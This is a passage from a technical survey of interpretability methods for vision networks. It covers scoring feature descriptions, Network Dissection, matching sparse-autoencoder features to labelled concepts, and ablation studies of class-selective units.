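A low description score has several possible causes. The feature may be incoherent, the description may be wrong, or the judge may be unable to recognise the pattern. One way to investigate is to keep the feature fixed and change how the description is produced, as Meissen and colleagues did with synthetic faces, tissue samples and satellite images:

| Examples given to GPT-4.1 | Faces, F1 (%) | Tissue, F1 (%) | Satellite, F1 (%) |
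|---|---|---|---|
| 1 example | 48.2 | 64.3 | 63.4 |
| 24 examples | 60.9 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| Only the strongest activations | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |
| Random choice above the best threshold | 65.0 | 69.9 | 71.2 |

On the faces, using 24 examples instead of 1 raised the score by almost 13 points. The features were the same, so the lower score must have reflected poor descriptions. An analyst using only one example would have underestimated how coherent these features were. A description score is therefore best read as a minimum for a feature's coherence, since a better description might raise it.

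The strongest activations were a poor basis for describing the real images. One feature in the tissue data responded to weak staining, but its strongest examples were empty slides, which contain no stain. GPT-4.1 did better with a random selection that included moderate activations. On the synthetic faces, which contain few such outliers, stronger activations generally led to better descriptions.

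The researchers also used a generator to create pairs of images that differed only in the target feature. On the faces, using these pairs instead of randomly chosen contrasting images raised F1 from 65.9 to 67.2 per cent, but it lowered the scores on the other two datasets. A generator can remove glasses from a face, but there is no clear way to remove the water from a satellite image of open water.

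To estimate how much imperfect descriptions lower a score, the researchers tested directions trained to detect known attributes of the faces. These directions scored 88.2 per cent with the correct labels and 85.2 per cent with GPT-4.1's descriptions, so imperfect descriptions lowered the score by about 3 points. The remaining 12 points of the shortfall from 100 per cent had other causes, such as directions that did not match their attributes exactly. Researchers can't separate the causes this way for SAE features, because those have no correct labels.

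High description scores can also mislead. "Cat faces, cat legs or the fronts of cars" might predict the activations of unit 4e:55 very well, although the unit is polysemantic. A similarity score would be more likely to reveal the mixture, since cats and cars look different. The stripes feature would have a low similarity score but a high description score. Using both scores would help analysts recognise these cases, provided they also check whether the description is a list of unrelated things.

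### Scores as training targets

Once a score is easy to compute, researchers can use it to choose or train models. Zimmermann and colleagues say they hope for this and call for a version of their score that an optimiser could use directly during training.

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, used the MonoSemanticity score to tune SAEs. In a Top-k SAE, only the *k* strongest features for each image contribute to the reconstruction, so ordinary training puts no pressure on the others to stay inactive. The researchers added a penalty that pushes these unselected activations towards zero, and also tested a second penalty that concentrates activation in fewer features. They chose the strength of each penalty to raise the MonoSemanticity score as much as possible without worsening reconstruction, though the score is not part of either penalty.

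The first penalty raised the mean score in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and *k*. For CLIP on ImageNet with *k* set to 64, the score rose from 0.464 to 0.505. For a supervised vision transformer with *k* set to 32, it rose from 0.346 to 0.474. Most of the gains were below 0.1, and in Pach and colleagues' study, people barely did better than chance at detecting differences that small between two features. A small average gain could still be worthwhile if it came from large improvements in some features.

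Jacquier and colleagues had tuned the penalties to one score, so they checked the result with another, class purity. This is the share of the images activating a feature that belong to the most common ImageNet class among them. For the same supervised model, class purity rose from 24 to 38 per cent, which makes it less likely that the gain is peculiar to one encoder. But class purity, like the first score, favours narrow features, so a feature for stripes would score low on both.

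The paper's other evidence is the researchers' own inspection of examples. A stronger test would ask new participants to predict the activations of features from the tuned and untuned SAEs, using images from the whole range of activations. Existing agreement between a score and people was measured on features that nobody had optimised for that score, and may not hold for features that were.

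## Comparing features with labelled concepts

Researchers can also test coherence using images in which people have already marked concepts such as wheels, stripes or snow. If a feature is active where one of these concepts appears and inactive elsewhere, they can name it after that concept and score it by the degree of overlap. Nobody has to describe each feature, so the test is easy to repeat on thousands of features. But the result depends on which concepts the labels cover.

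### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced this approach for single units of convolutional networks. They merged several labelled datasets into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept, while textures and scenes apply to the whole image. The method has four steps:

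1. Threshold. Run every image through the network and find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions.
2. Mark. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark every pixel that reaches the threshold.
3. Compare. For each concept, count the pixels that both the unit and the label mark, and divide by the number that at least one of them marks. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
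4. Name. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the label "wheel" marks 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both sets. The IoU is 400/3,600, or 0.11, so the unit counts as a wheel detector.

A cutoff of 0.04 is stricter than it looks, because the threshold in the first step limits how high the IoU can go. If grey covers 20 per cent of all pixels, a unit that responds only to grey still marks 0.5 per cent of them, so its IoU cannot exceed 0.025. No colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels can reach the cutoff. The IoU therefore depends on how many pixels a concept covers as well as on how selectively the unit responds to it.

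A unit with a low IoU can still be a good detector. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found a unit whose IoU with aeroplanes was only 0.09. Its peak activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with 85.6 per cent accuracy, averaged over aeroplane and other images, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

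### Counts by layer

To check the names against human judgement, the researchers showed people 15 image patches for each unit in AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, which had been trained to recognise scenes. They asked whether a phrase, taken from either Network Dissection or a person, described most of the patches. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks down the results by type of concept.

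| Layer | Units people could interpret | Colours and textures | Parts and objects | Human phrases accepted (%) | Network Dissection names accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 82 | 37 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 76 | 56 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 122 | 83 | 54 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 144 | 82 | 59 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 130 | 91 | 71 |

The remaining units, whose types are not shown, respond to materials or whole scenes. Early layers mostly detect colours and textures, and later ones mostly detect objects. In every layer, people accepted fewer of the automatic names than of the human phrases. The gap was widest in the first layer, where Broden has suitable names for fewer than half of the patterns. The comparison leaves out units that people could not interpret, so it does not show how often Network Dissection names a unit that looks meaningless to people.

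In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues replaced the hand-made labels with those of a segmentation model that recognises 1,825 concepts, and raised the share of positions above the threshold to 1 per cent. In VGG-16, also trained on scenes, the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the counts were 28, 25, 9 and 8. The network had learned to detect objects even though its training labels named only scenes.

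These figures count distinct concepts, and researchers have also used such counts to rank whole networks. Zhou and colleagues put ResNet first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept, and VGG came first when they divided the number of concepts by the number of units. Widening AlexNet's last layer from 256 to 768 units also increased the number of concepts, although widening it further made little difference. The count therefore measures how many listed concepts a layer covers, not how coherent a typical unit is. That may be why the later human study of nine models found none easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

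### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues tested whether any direction in a layer would match a concept as well as a single unit does. They applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which made each of the 256 new directions a mixture of all the old units but preserved the information in the layer. After the rotation, the number of distinct concepts that matched a direction fell by 80 per cent.

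The rotation need not affect the network's output, because the next layer could reverse it. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the later layers, and accuracy was 51.7 per cent on rotated activations and 51.9 per cent on unrotated ones. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate even if the units of one match far fewer concepts.

This experiment shows that units match concepts better than random directions do, but not that they match better than directions chosen by dictionary learning. It is therefore compatible with the later finding that people found dictionary elements easier to understand than units.

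It also gives a reason to look beyond the top-activating images. For the best "head" direction in the rotated layer, these images looked highly consistent, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

### Coherent features without a label

A feature can be coherent and still score badly because nobody labelled the pattern it responds to. Bau and colleagues acknowledged this problem with Broden. For example, InceptionV1 has units that respond to curves at one orientation, which match no entry in a list of objects, textures and colours.

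*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) describes stranger features in dictionaries learned from DINOv2, including one that is active on barbers but not on their customers, one that responds to the shadows of dogs, and one that is active along the edges of petals. Most people would recognise these patterns once they saw the examples, but few would think to list them in advance. So although a close match with a label is good evidence that a feature is coherent, the lack of a match is only weak evidence that it is not.

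Rocchi and colleagues suggest using labelled concepts as a partial reference for evaluating a whole dictionary. They train a direction for each labelled concept and test whether a few SAE features, combined with positive weights, can reproduce it. Leftover features do not count against the SAE, since they may represent something the labels omit. But if no features resemble concepts that should be present, that is a reason to doubt the dictionary.

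### Collages of known objects

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing labels by making the images themselves. Fel and colleagues used an image generator to create 9 to 20 different objects in each of twelve categories, including gems, birds and books. They then made collages of four objects from the same category and passed them through a vision model. For each category, they trained a dictionary with as many features as the category had objects, using 2,000 collages for training and 2,000 for testing.

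If the dictionary separates the objects, each object should have its own feature, so the researchers found the feature and activation threshold that best predicted whether each object was in the collage. On DINOv2, average accuracy was 76.8 per cent for k-means, 81.4 per cent for a Top-k SAE and 94.8 per cent for the researchers' Archetypal SAE, whose directions must be weighted averages of real activations. Results for three other vision models were similar.

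The lower scores are less impressive than they look. Each object is missing from most collages, so always answering "absent" is right in 1 − 4/*n* of cases, where *n* is the number of objects in the category. This baseline is 56 per cent for 9 objects and 80 per cent for 20. If the twelve categories ranged from 9 to 20 objects, with one category of each size, the baseline would average 71 per cent. The Top-k SAE would then have closed just over a third of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, and the Archetypal SAE about four fifths.

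The benchmark shows that some methods fail to separate objects even in simple pictures. It is weaker evidence about photographs, where objects overlap, some usually occur together, and nobody knows how many features a dictionary should have.

### Matching SAE features to attributes

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, returned to real photographs, using two annotated datasets. CUB describes birds by 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO lists 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. They trained SAEs on the summary vectors that CLIP and DINOv2 produce, one per image, so the test measures whether a feature is active on the right images, not whether it is active in the right place within them.

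A feature counts as active when its activation is above zero. The simplest procedure, one-to-one matching, pairs each attribute with the feature that has the highest F1 score. Unlike accuracy, F1 is zero for a feature that never activates.

One-to-one matching can underestimate an SAE, because a dictionary may divide an attribute among several features. Suppose an attribute is present in images 1 to 6 of 10. Feature A activates on half of these images and on no others, and feature B finds two more but makes one mistake:

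| Features | Active on images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 4, 5, 9 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

To find such groups, Klotz and colleagues developed a version of matching pursuit, a method that builds up an approximation one piece at a time:

1. Select the feature that best matches the attribute, in this case A.
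2. Cross off the images it has already found. Images 4, 5 and 6 remain.
3. Select the feature that best matches the remaining images, which is B.
4. Treat the group as active whenever any of its features is active, and keep the new feature only if the group's F1 score improves. Here it rises from 0.67 to 0.83.
5. Repeat until a new feature no longer helps or the group reaches its maximum size.

If a third feature were active on images 6, 7 and 8, it would add the one missing image that has the concept, but also two images that don't. The group's F1 would fall to 0.80, so the procedure would stop at A and B.

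The researchers select features by F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision. Adding features to a group can fill gaps but cannot remove mistakes, so it is better to start with features that make few. For example, a feature that is active on all ten images has an F1 of 0.75, so F1 would select it before A. Adding more features would then leave the score at 0.75, because the group would already be active on every image. Under F0.5, this feature scores 0.65 and A scores 0.83, so the procedure starts with A and reaches the better group.

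Matching pursuit found better matches than the one-to-one procedure for every type of SAE. It also worked better than taking the features with the highest individual scores, which often respond to the same images. For a Matryoshka SAE with 256 features, trained on CLIP's vectors for COCO, groups of up to ten features scored 0.34 when chosen by matching pursuit and 0.08 when chosen by individual score. With 2,048 features, the scores were 0.40 and 0.16. All four figures are corrected for chance matches.

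However, large groups of features are harder to understand. When the researchers allowed up to 20 features per attribute in one SAE, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer, but a few used more than ten. They recommend a limit of three, since scores barely improve beyond that.

Poor matches have several causes, including wrong labels. For the attribute "orange upperparts", three of the four images that most strongly activated the matched features showed birds with orange underparts, so the features evidently represented the colour but not its position. For "striped breast", one of the images showed clear stripes but was mislabelled. For the rare attribute "purple underparts", none of the four images showed it, probably because the SAE had seen too few examples.

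### Checking a score on an untrained SAE

The best match among thousands of features will look fairly good even if the features are random. Klotz and colleagues therefore repeated the matching with an untrained SAE of the same size, which has random weights but receives the same vectors from the trained vision model. The untrained SAE's score rose steadily as the number of features grew from 128 to 4,096. They subtracted this score from the trained SAE's score.

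They used the same idea to test the scores themselves. If a score measures what an SAE has learned, it should drop when the trained SAE is replaced by an untrained one or by random activations. For SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors, the results were:

| Score | What it measures | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| F1 matching, with one feature or a group | Agreement with labels | Clearly lower for untrained SAEs and random activations |
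| MonoSemanticity | Similarity of the images that activate a feature | Little difference on either dataset |
| FMS | How well a trained predictor can relate features to attributes | Little difference on birds, but a drop on COCO |
| CKNNA | Whether images with similar vectors also have similar SAE activations | Lower for random activations, but higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones |

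The CKNNA result is less surprising given that random projections tend to preserve the distances between vectors. An untrained SAE can therefore keep similar images together without learning any concepts.

The result for the MonoSemanticity score concerns its average over a whole SAE, and Klotz and colleagues point out that the score was not designed to be used this way. It may still help to compare features within one SAE. But an average that is about the same before and after training cannot show that training has produced more coherent features. A measure of coherence must at least change with training, although a score that does so could still be measuring something else.

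### Changing one attribute at a time

If most birds with spotted breasts in a dataset stand on the ground, a feature that responds to leaf litter will match the label "spotted breast" quite well. To separate such features from those that respond to the attribute itself, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect.

In the bird pairs, called synCUB, the editor replaces one labelled attribute with another, such as a solid breast with a spotted one, and leaves the bird's pose and background unchanged. In the COCO pairs, called synCOCO, the editor only removes objects, because adding them often produces an implausible scene.

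Editing did not always work, so the researchers kept only 2,933 of 3,063 bird pairs and 2,534 of 9,000 COCO pairs. They inspected every COCO pair they kept, but only the bird pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. When they later checked 150 unflagged bird pairs without knowing their status, they rejected 10.7 per cent, so perhaps a tenth of the unflagged pairs in the benchmark are faulty.

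The researchers then test whether the groups found by matching pursuit switch on and off as they should. For each pair, the change in a group is 1 if it switches on after the edit, −1 if it switches off and 0 otherwise. The TAPAScore (targeted attribute perturbation alignment score) is

TAPAScore = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

Suppose that, over ten edits from solid to spotted breasts, the "spotted" group switches on four times and off once, an average change of 0.3. The "solid" group switches off five times and never on, an average of −0.5. The score is 0.3 − (−0.5) = 0.8. The maximum score is 2 for the bird pairs but 1 for the COCO pairs, because the COCO pairs have no added attribute. Scores from the two sets are therefore not directly comparable. The score also ignores changes in strength, so if the "solid" group weakened greatly but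 stayed above zero, the change would count as 0.

Random switching in both directions would average out to about zero, and scores were close to zero for untrained SAEs and random activations. Groups matched to attributes that the edit should not have affected switched on or off in 12 per cent of cases on synCOCO and 21 per cent on synCUB. The researchers consider these rates low, but about one unrelated group in five still changed on synCUB's bird images, either because the edit altered something else or because the group was not specific to its attribute.

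### Why larger dictionaries matched better but responded worse

Klotz and colleagues tested six dictionary sizes, from 128 to 4,096 features, and four types of SAE, including JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. They report most of the scores as curves. For birds, the curves show the following patterns, with match scores corrected by the untrained SAE:

| Vision model and SAE | Match with labels | Response to edits (TAPAScore) |
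|---|---|---|
| CLIP, BatchTopK | Best at 512 features | Follows the match score |
| CLIP, Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Follows the match score |
| CLIP, Top-k | Best at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| CLIP, JumpReLU | Rises from 256 to 4,096 | Roughly stable |
| DINOv2, BatchTopK | Best at 512 | Roughly stable |
| DINOv2, Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Best at the largest sizes |
| DINOv2, Top-k | Rises up to 2,048 | Best at 256 to 512, then falls less than for CLIP |
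| DINOv2, JumpReLU | Best at 4,096 | Best at 256 to 512, then falls moderately |

The two measures diverged most for the Top-k SAEs. As the dictionary grew, their features matched the labels better but responded less reliably when the editor changed the attribute. Results on COCO were similar. With CLIP, matches improved up to about 512 to 1,024 features and then levelled off, while the response to edits declined at larger sizes for every SAE type except Matryoshka. The Matryoshka SAEs responded best at 2,048 features, but their scores were lower overall. With DINOv2, the decline was mild.

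This is probably because a larger dictionary has more features that occur with an attribute without representing it. In a Top-k SAE with 2,048 features, the four top-activating images for the feature that best matched "sports ball" all showed tennis, and one had no visible ball. Such a feature matches the label because balls and tennis courts appear together. If the editor removes the ball, the court and the player remain, so the feature may well stay active. Subtracting the untrained SAE's score does not correct for this, because the trained SAE has learned a real pattern, though not the labelled one.

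Larger dictionaries may also split an attribute into narrower features, such as one for spotted breasts on a particular species. These features would match the original photographs, in which species and markings go together, but might not respond when the editor puts spots on a different bird. The study does not test how much each explanation contributes.

The match score is therefore an unreliable substitute for the response to edits. Across the SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors, the two were positively correlated on birds, but on COCO the correlation was close to zero for groups of features and negative for single features.

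The researchers conclude that moderate dictionary sizes are best. This is reasonable advice for SAEs trained on datasets like these, although the DINOv2 Matryoshka results are an exception. Even the largest dictionary was small compared with the 65,536 features in Kulkarni and colleagues' SAE. On birds, the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs became worse at reconstructing new images as they grew, which suggests the dataset was too small for them. An SAE trained on millions of images might do best with a much larger dictionary.

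Simple classifiers trained on the same vectors predicted the bird attributes much better than any SAE's features did. The vision models' vectors therefore contain a lot of information about these attributes that the SAEs do not isolate in a few features.

### Responding to an attribute and using it

The TAPAScore, which Klotz and colleagues describe as a test of causal alignment, tests whether changing an attribute in the image changes the feature, but not whether changing the feature changes the model's output. The one-attribute pairs are therefore evidence of what a feature responds to, and so of its coherence, but not of its importance.

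The researchers suggest testing the matched features' influence directly by using them to steer a classifier's predictions. How well a feature matches a concept may be related to its influence. Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that units with a higher IoU tended to be important for more classes, but they could establish this only by removing the units.

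## Removing single units and groups of units

The most direct test of importance is ablation, in which researchers disable part of a trained network and measure how much the output changes. Two ablation studies from 2018 seemed to disagree, mostly because they measured different things. One found that units with a strong preference for one class were no more important than other units. The other found that removing such a unit could make the network much worse at recognizing particular classes.

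### What researchers remove and what they measure

To ablate a unit, researchers fix its activation at a constant, so that it no longer depends on the image. In a convolutional network, they do this at every position in the unit's channel. They do not retrain the network, because other units could then learn to replace the missing one.

The constant that replaces a unit's activation is usually zero or the unit's average, and the better choice depends on the unit. If a unit's activation is 0 on nine images and 5 on a tenth, setting it to zero changes only the tenth, while setting it to its average of 0.5 changes all ten. But if a unit's activation always lies between 9 and 11, setting it to 10 changes little, and setting it to zero takes it far outside its normal range. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared the two constants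 on a convolutional network and found that zero did less damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of language models, treats zero and the mean as interventions of different strength, so experiments that use different constants are not directly comparable.

Researchers can measure the effect of removing a unit or group of units as a change in accuracy, in a logit, or in the loss (the error that training minimises). Accuracy changes only if the network's top answer changes, so it doesn't measure a drop in confidence that leaves the answer the same.

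Accuracy can also refer to one class or to all of them. If every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so a large drop in one class among hundreds barely changes it. Suppose a network has 365 classes. Removing hypothetical unit A lowers accuracy by 20 points in one class and has no effect on the others, so overall accuracy falls by 20/365, or about 0.05 points. Removing hypothetical unit B lowers accuracy by half a point in every class, so overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points. B is about nine times as important as A if importance is measured by overall accuracy, but A is 40 times as important as B if it is measured by the drop in the worst-affected class.

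### Class selectivity

Both 2018 studies examined class selectivity, the degree to which a unit responds to one class more than to the others. Morcos and colleagues calculated it as

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average activation over all other classes. Selectivity is 0 if every class activates the unit equally and 1 if only one class activates it.

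Class selectivity differs from coherence. CIFAR-10, one of the datasets in the study, has ten classes of small photographs, including cats and cars. A polysemantic unit with an activation of 1 on cats and cars and 0 on everything else would have a μ₂ of 1/9 and a selectivity of 0.8. A unit that responded to fur, with an activation of 1 on cats, dogs, deer and horses and 0 on everything else, would have a μ₂ of 3/9 and a selectivity of only 0.5, even though people could easily name its pattern. Evidence about class-selective units therefore applies only partly to coherent features. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested selectivity for features.

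### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues studied why some networks do well on new images while others only memorise their training examples. They removed units in random order and found that networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images also withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. Networks that do well on new images therefore seemed to depend less on any one unit.

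The researchers then removed units one at a time and compared the increase in loss with each unit's selectivity. In a small network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the rank correlation was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than others. They warned that trying to understand networks through their highly selective units may be misleading.

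Most of the −0.428 correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Selectivity also rises with depth, while the damage from removing a unit falls, so combining all the layers would produce a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated within each layer. The result is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that selective units may harm a network, but better evidence that selectivity does not identify the units with the largest effect on average performance.

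### The bed unit

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment and also recorded accuracy on each class. One of their networks was an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, with a unit in its last convolutional layer that responds to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 points on "bedroom". Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points.

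For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Some class will always do worst by chance, so these figures need a baseline. Suppose removing a unit changes the result for 10 of the 200 test images in each class, and each change is equally likely to be an improvement or an error. The largest drop among 365 classes would then be about 5 points, even though the unit had no systematic effect. The drops for the bed and waterfall units are much larger. The researchers also removed random directions from the layer, which lowered accuracy on the worst-affected classes less than removing units did.

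Zhou and colleagues found, as Morcos and colleagues had, that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less. They also found that removing these units caused a larger drop in accuracy for the worst-affected class. The two findings are compatible if selective units mainly affect a few classes, as unit A does in the invented example. Gains in other classes can also offset the losses.

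However, averaging over classes can't fully explain the earlier result. The most negative correlation came from a network with ten classes, where losing 20 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 2 points, which is easy to detect. Differences between layers probably contributed to that result, and redundancy, discussed below, may have too.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether what a unit detects predicts which class is most harmed by removing it. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks, using each unit's overlap with the labelled concepts from Network Dissection. For the units of two other networks, it identified the worst-affected class 38.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for random guessing among 365 classes. A unit's overlap with labelled concepts is therefore a useful guide to which class depends on it most, although the classifier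 was wrong for most units.

Different uses of the word "interpretable" have added to the confusion. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* that interpretable units are not critical to performance on new data. By "interpretable" they meant units with high class selectivity, so their conclusion does not cover units like the fur detector.

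### Removing groups of units

Zhou and colleagues next removed several units for each class, one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered that class's accuracy most. Class accuracy fell by about 28 points on average with five of the layer's 256 units removed, and by more than 40 points with ten removed. Removing units at random made almost no difference. The researchers seem to have chosen the units on the same images they used to measure the drop in accuracy. If so, the figures are somewhat too high, because the search would have favored units whose removal happened to lower accuracy on those particular images.

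In 2020, Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking the units on training images and measuring the drop in accuracy on new ones. They removed units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scene classes. For a single class, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on images of that class and the accuracy on all other images. A network that never predicted "ski resort" would score 50 per cent for that class.

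| Units removed, of 512 | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" (%) | Accuracy over all classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0 | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The 492 least important | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The four units most important for recognising ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, a balanced accuracy of 81.4 per cent means that it recognises about 63 per cent of ski resorts. It would recognise about 28 per cent with those four units removed, and about 7 per cent with 20 removed.

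As the last two rows of the table show, the network can barely recognise ski resorts without the top 20 units, so the remaining 492 do not adequately replace them. With only those 20 units, it does almost as well on ski resorts as before. The pattern was similar for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered average balanced accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it only 3.6 points below the full network's.

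Bau and colleagues chose these units for their effect on the output and then looked at what they detect. To test whether coherent units are important, researchers should choose units for what they detect and then measure their effect. The same study did this with an image generator trained on photographs of churches, using the 20 units in one layer that best matched the trees in the generated pictures. Removing them reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3 per cent across 10,000 pictures. The buildings remained, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Nearly half of the tree area also remained, so other units must help generate trees too.

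The researchers also set 20 door units to a high activation at different places in the picture. Doors appeared on buildings, most easily where there had been a window, but almost never in trees or the sky. A unit's effect therefore depends on what the rest of the network computes, and a test in only one place could miss that effect.

### Two redundant units

Removing units one at a time can hide a feature's importance when more than one unit represents it. Suppose units A and B both have an activation of 1 when a photograph shows snow. The classifier outputs "ski resort" if that class scores above 2, the score of the next best class.

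If the two units' contributions add up, the score is 3A + 3B. If a later layer instead caps the combined signal, the score is 3 × min(1, A + B), and one active unit is enough to reach the maximum.

| Units removed | Score if contributions add up | Score with a cap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | Ski resort |
| A | 3 | 3 | Ski resort |
| B | 3 | 3 | Ski resort |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | Another class |

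In both cases, the answer stays the same when one unit is removed and changes when both are. If the contributions add up, removing one unit halves the score, which a researcher who records the score will notice. With a cap, the score does not change until both units are removed. The single-unit test then gives each unit an importance of zero, even though the network cannot recognise the ski resort when both are missing.

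Testing every combination is impractical because a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and about 2.8 billion groups of four. A search that removes the unit whose loss does the most damage at each step is faster, but it can overlook a redundant pair because removing either unit alone does no damage.

Some training methods encourage redundancy. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so the network can't rely on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to half the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer at each step, removing single units from the trained network reduced accuracy on individual classes much less. Fewer of the layer's units also matched labelled concepts. A small effect from removing one unit may therefore reflect how the network was trained more than whether it uses the feature.

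*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) measured the effect of redundancy in small transformers that do not process images. Removing a single component from one group lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 per cent, while removing the whole group lowered it by 43.8 per cent.

### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argued that ablation leaves a further question open. It removes a unit from a network that has learned to rely on it, so it can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units at all. They therefore changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

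loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. The researchers trained 20 copies of each network at every setting.

For a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as without a penalty. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity fell to about a twentieth of its usual level, and accuracy dropped by about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity did more harm, as even the smallest reward lowered the ResNet18's accuracy and a large one reduced it to about 25 per cent.

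A network could have avoided the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of units. The researchers checked this by searching for the most selective combinations in each layer. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed.

These results are compatible with the damage done by removing the bed unit. Ablation shows whether a trained network uses a unit, while changing the training shows whether a different network could perform the task without units of that kind. AlexNet relies on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms, even if a network trained with the penalty could recognise them from a combination of less selective units. An analyst who wants to explain an existing model therefore needs ablation. The training experiment also provides little evidence about coherent features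 in general, since a network could lower its average selectivity by replacing detectors for single classes with detectors for patterns that several classes share, such as fur.

The position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) proposes a more informative ablation test. If units that detect curves are important, removing them should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and removing the units most selective for curves should lower it the most. Researchers would then remove a combination of units that represents curves. If this lowers accuracy more than removing single units does, the network relies more on the combination. The same test would suit the learned directions in a dictionary.

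### Selectivity early in training

It is unclear why networks develop selective units if they can do without them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracks selectivity in ResNet-50 networks over 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

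The researchers removed units at different points in training, either starting with the most selective or in random order, and compared the damage. In the early and middle layers, removing selective units did more harm in the first epochs than later, but always less than random removal. In the last group of layers, removing selective units always did more harm than random removal.

They also penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, using a much stronger penalty than most of those in the 2020 study. The penalty caused a lasting loss of accuracy when it applied from the start of training, but the networks performed about as well as usual when it began after the first epoch. The researchers conclude that the selective units in these layers of a trained network are mostly left over from the start of training, when they were useful. They did not establish how the units helped.

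Ranadive and colleagues measured only overall accuracy, but this is less of a problem than in the earlier single-unit experiments because they removed more and more units. If each selective unit had been vital to a few classes, the losses would have added up. Their results suggest that a class-selective unit near the output is much more likely to be important than one in an earlier layer. The bed unit was in the last convolutional layer.

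### What carries over to vision transformers

The image experiments above used convolutional networks and, in one case, a small fully connected network. In a vision transformer, researchers usually remove attention heads, which pass information between patches, or neurons in the feedforward blocks, which process each patch separately.

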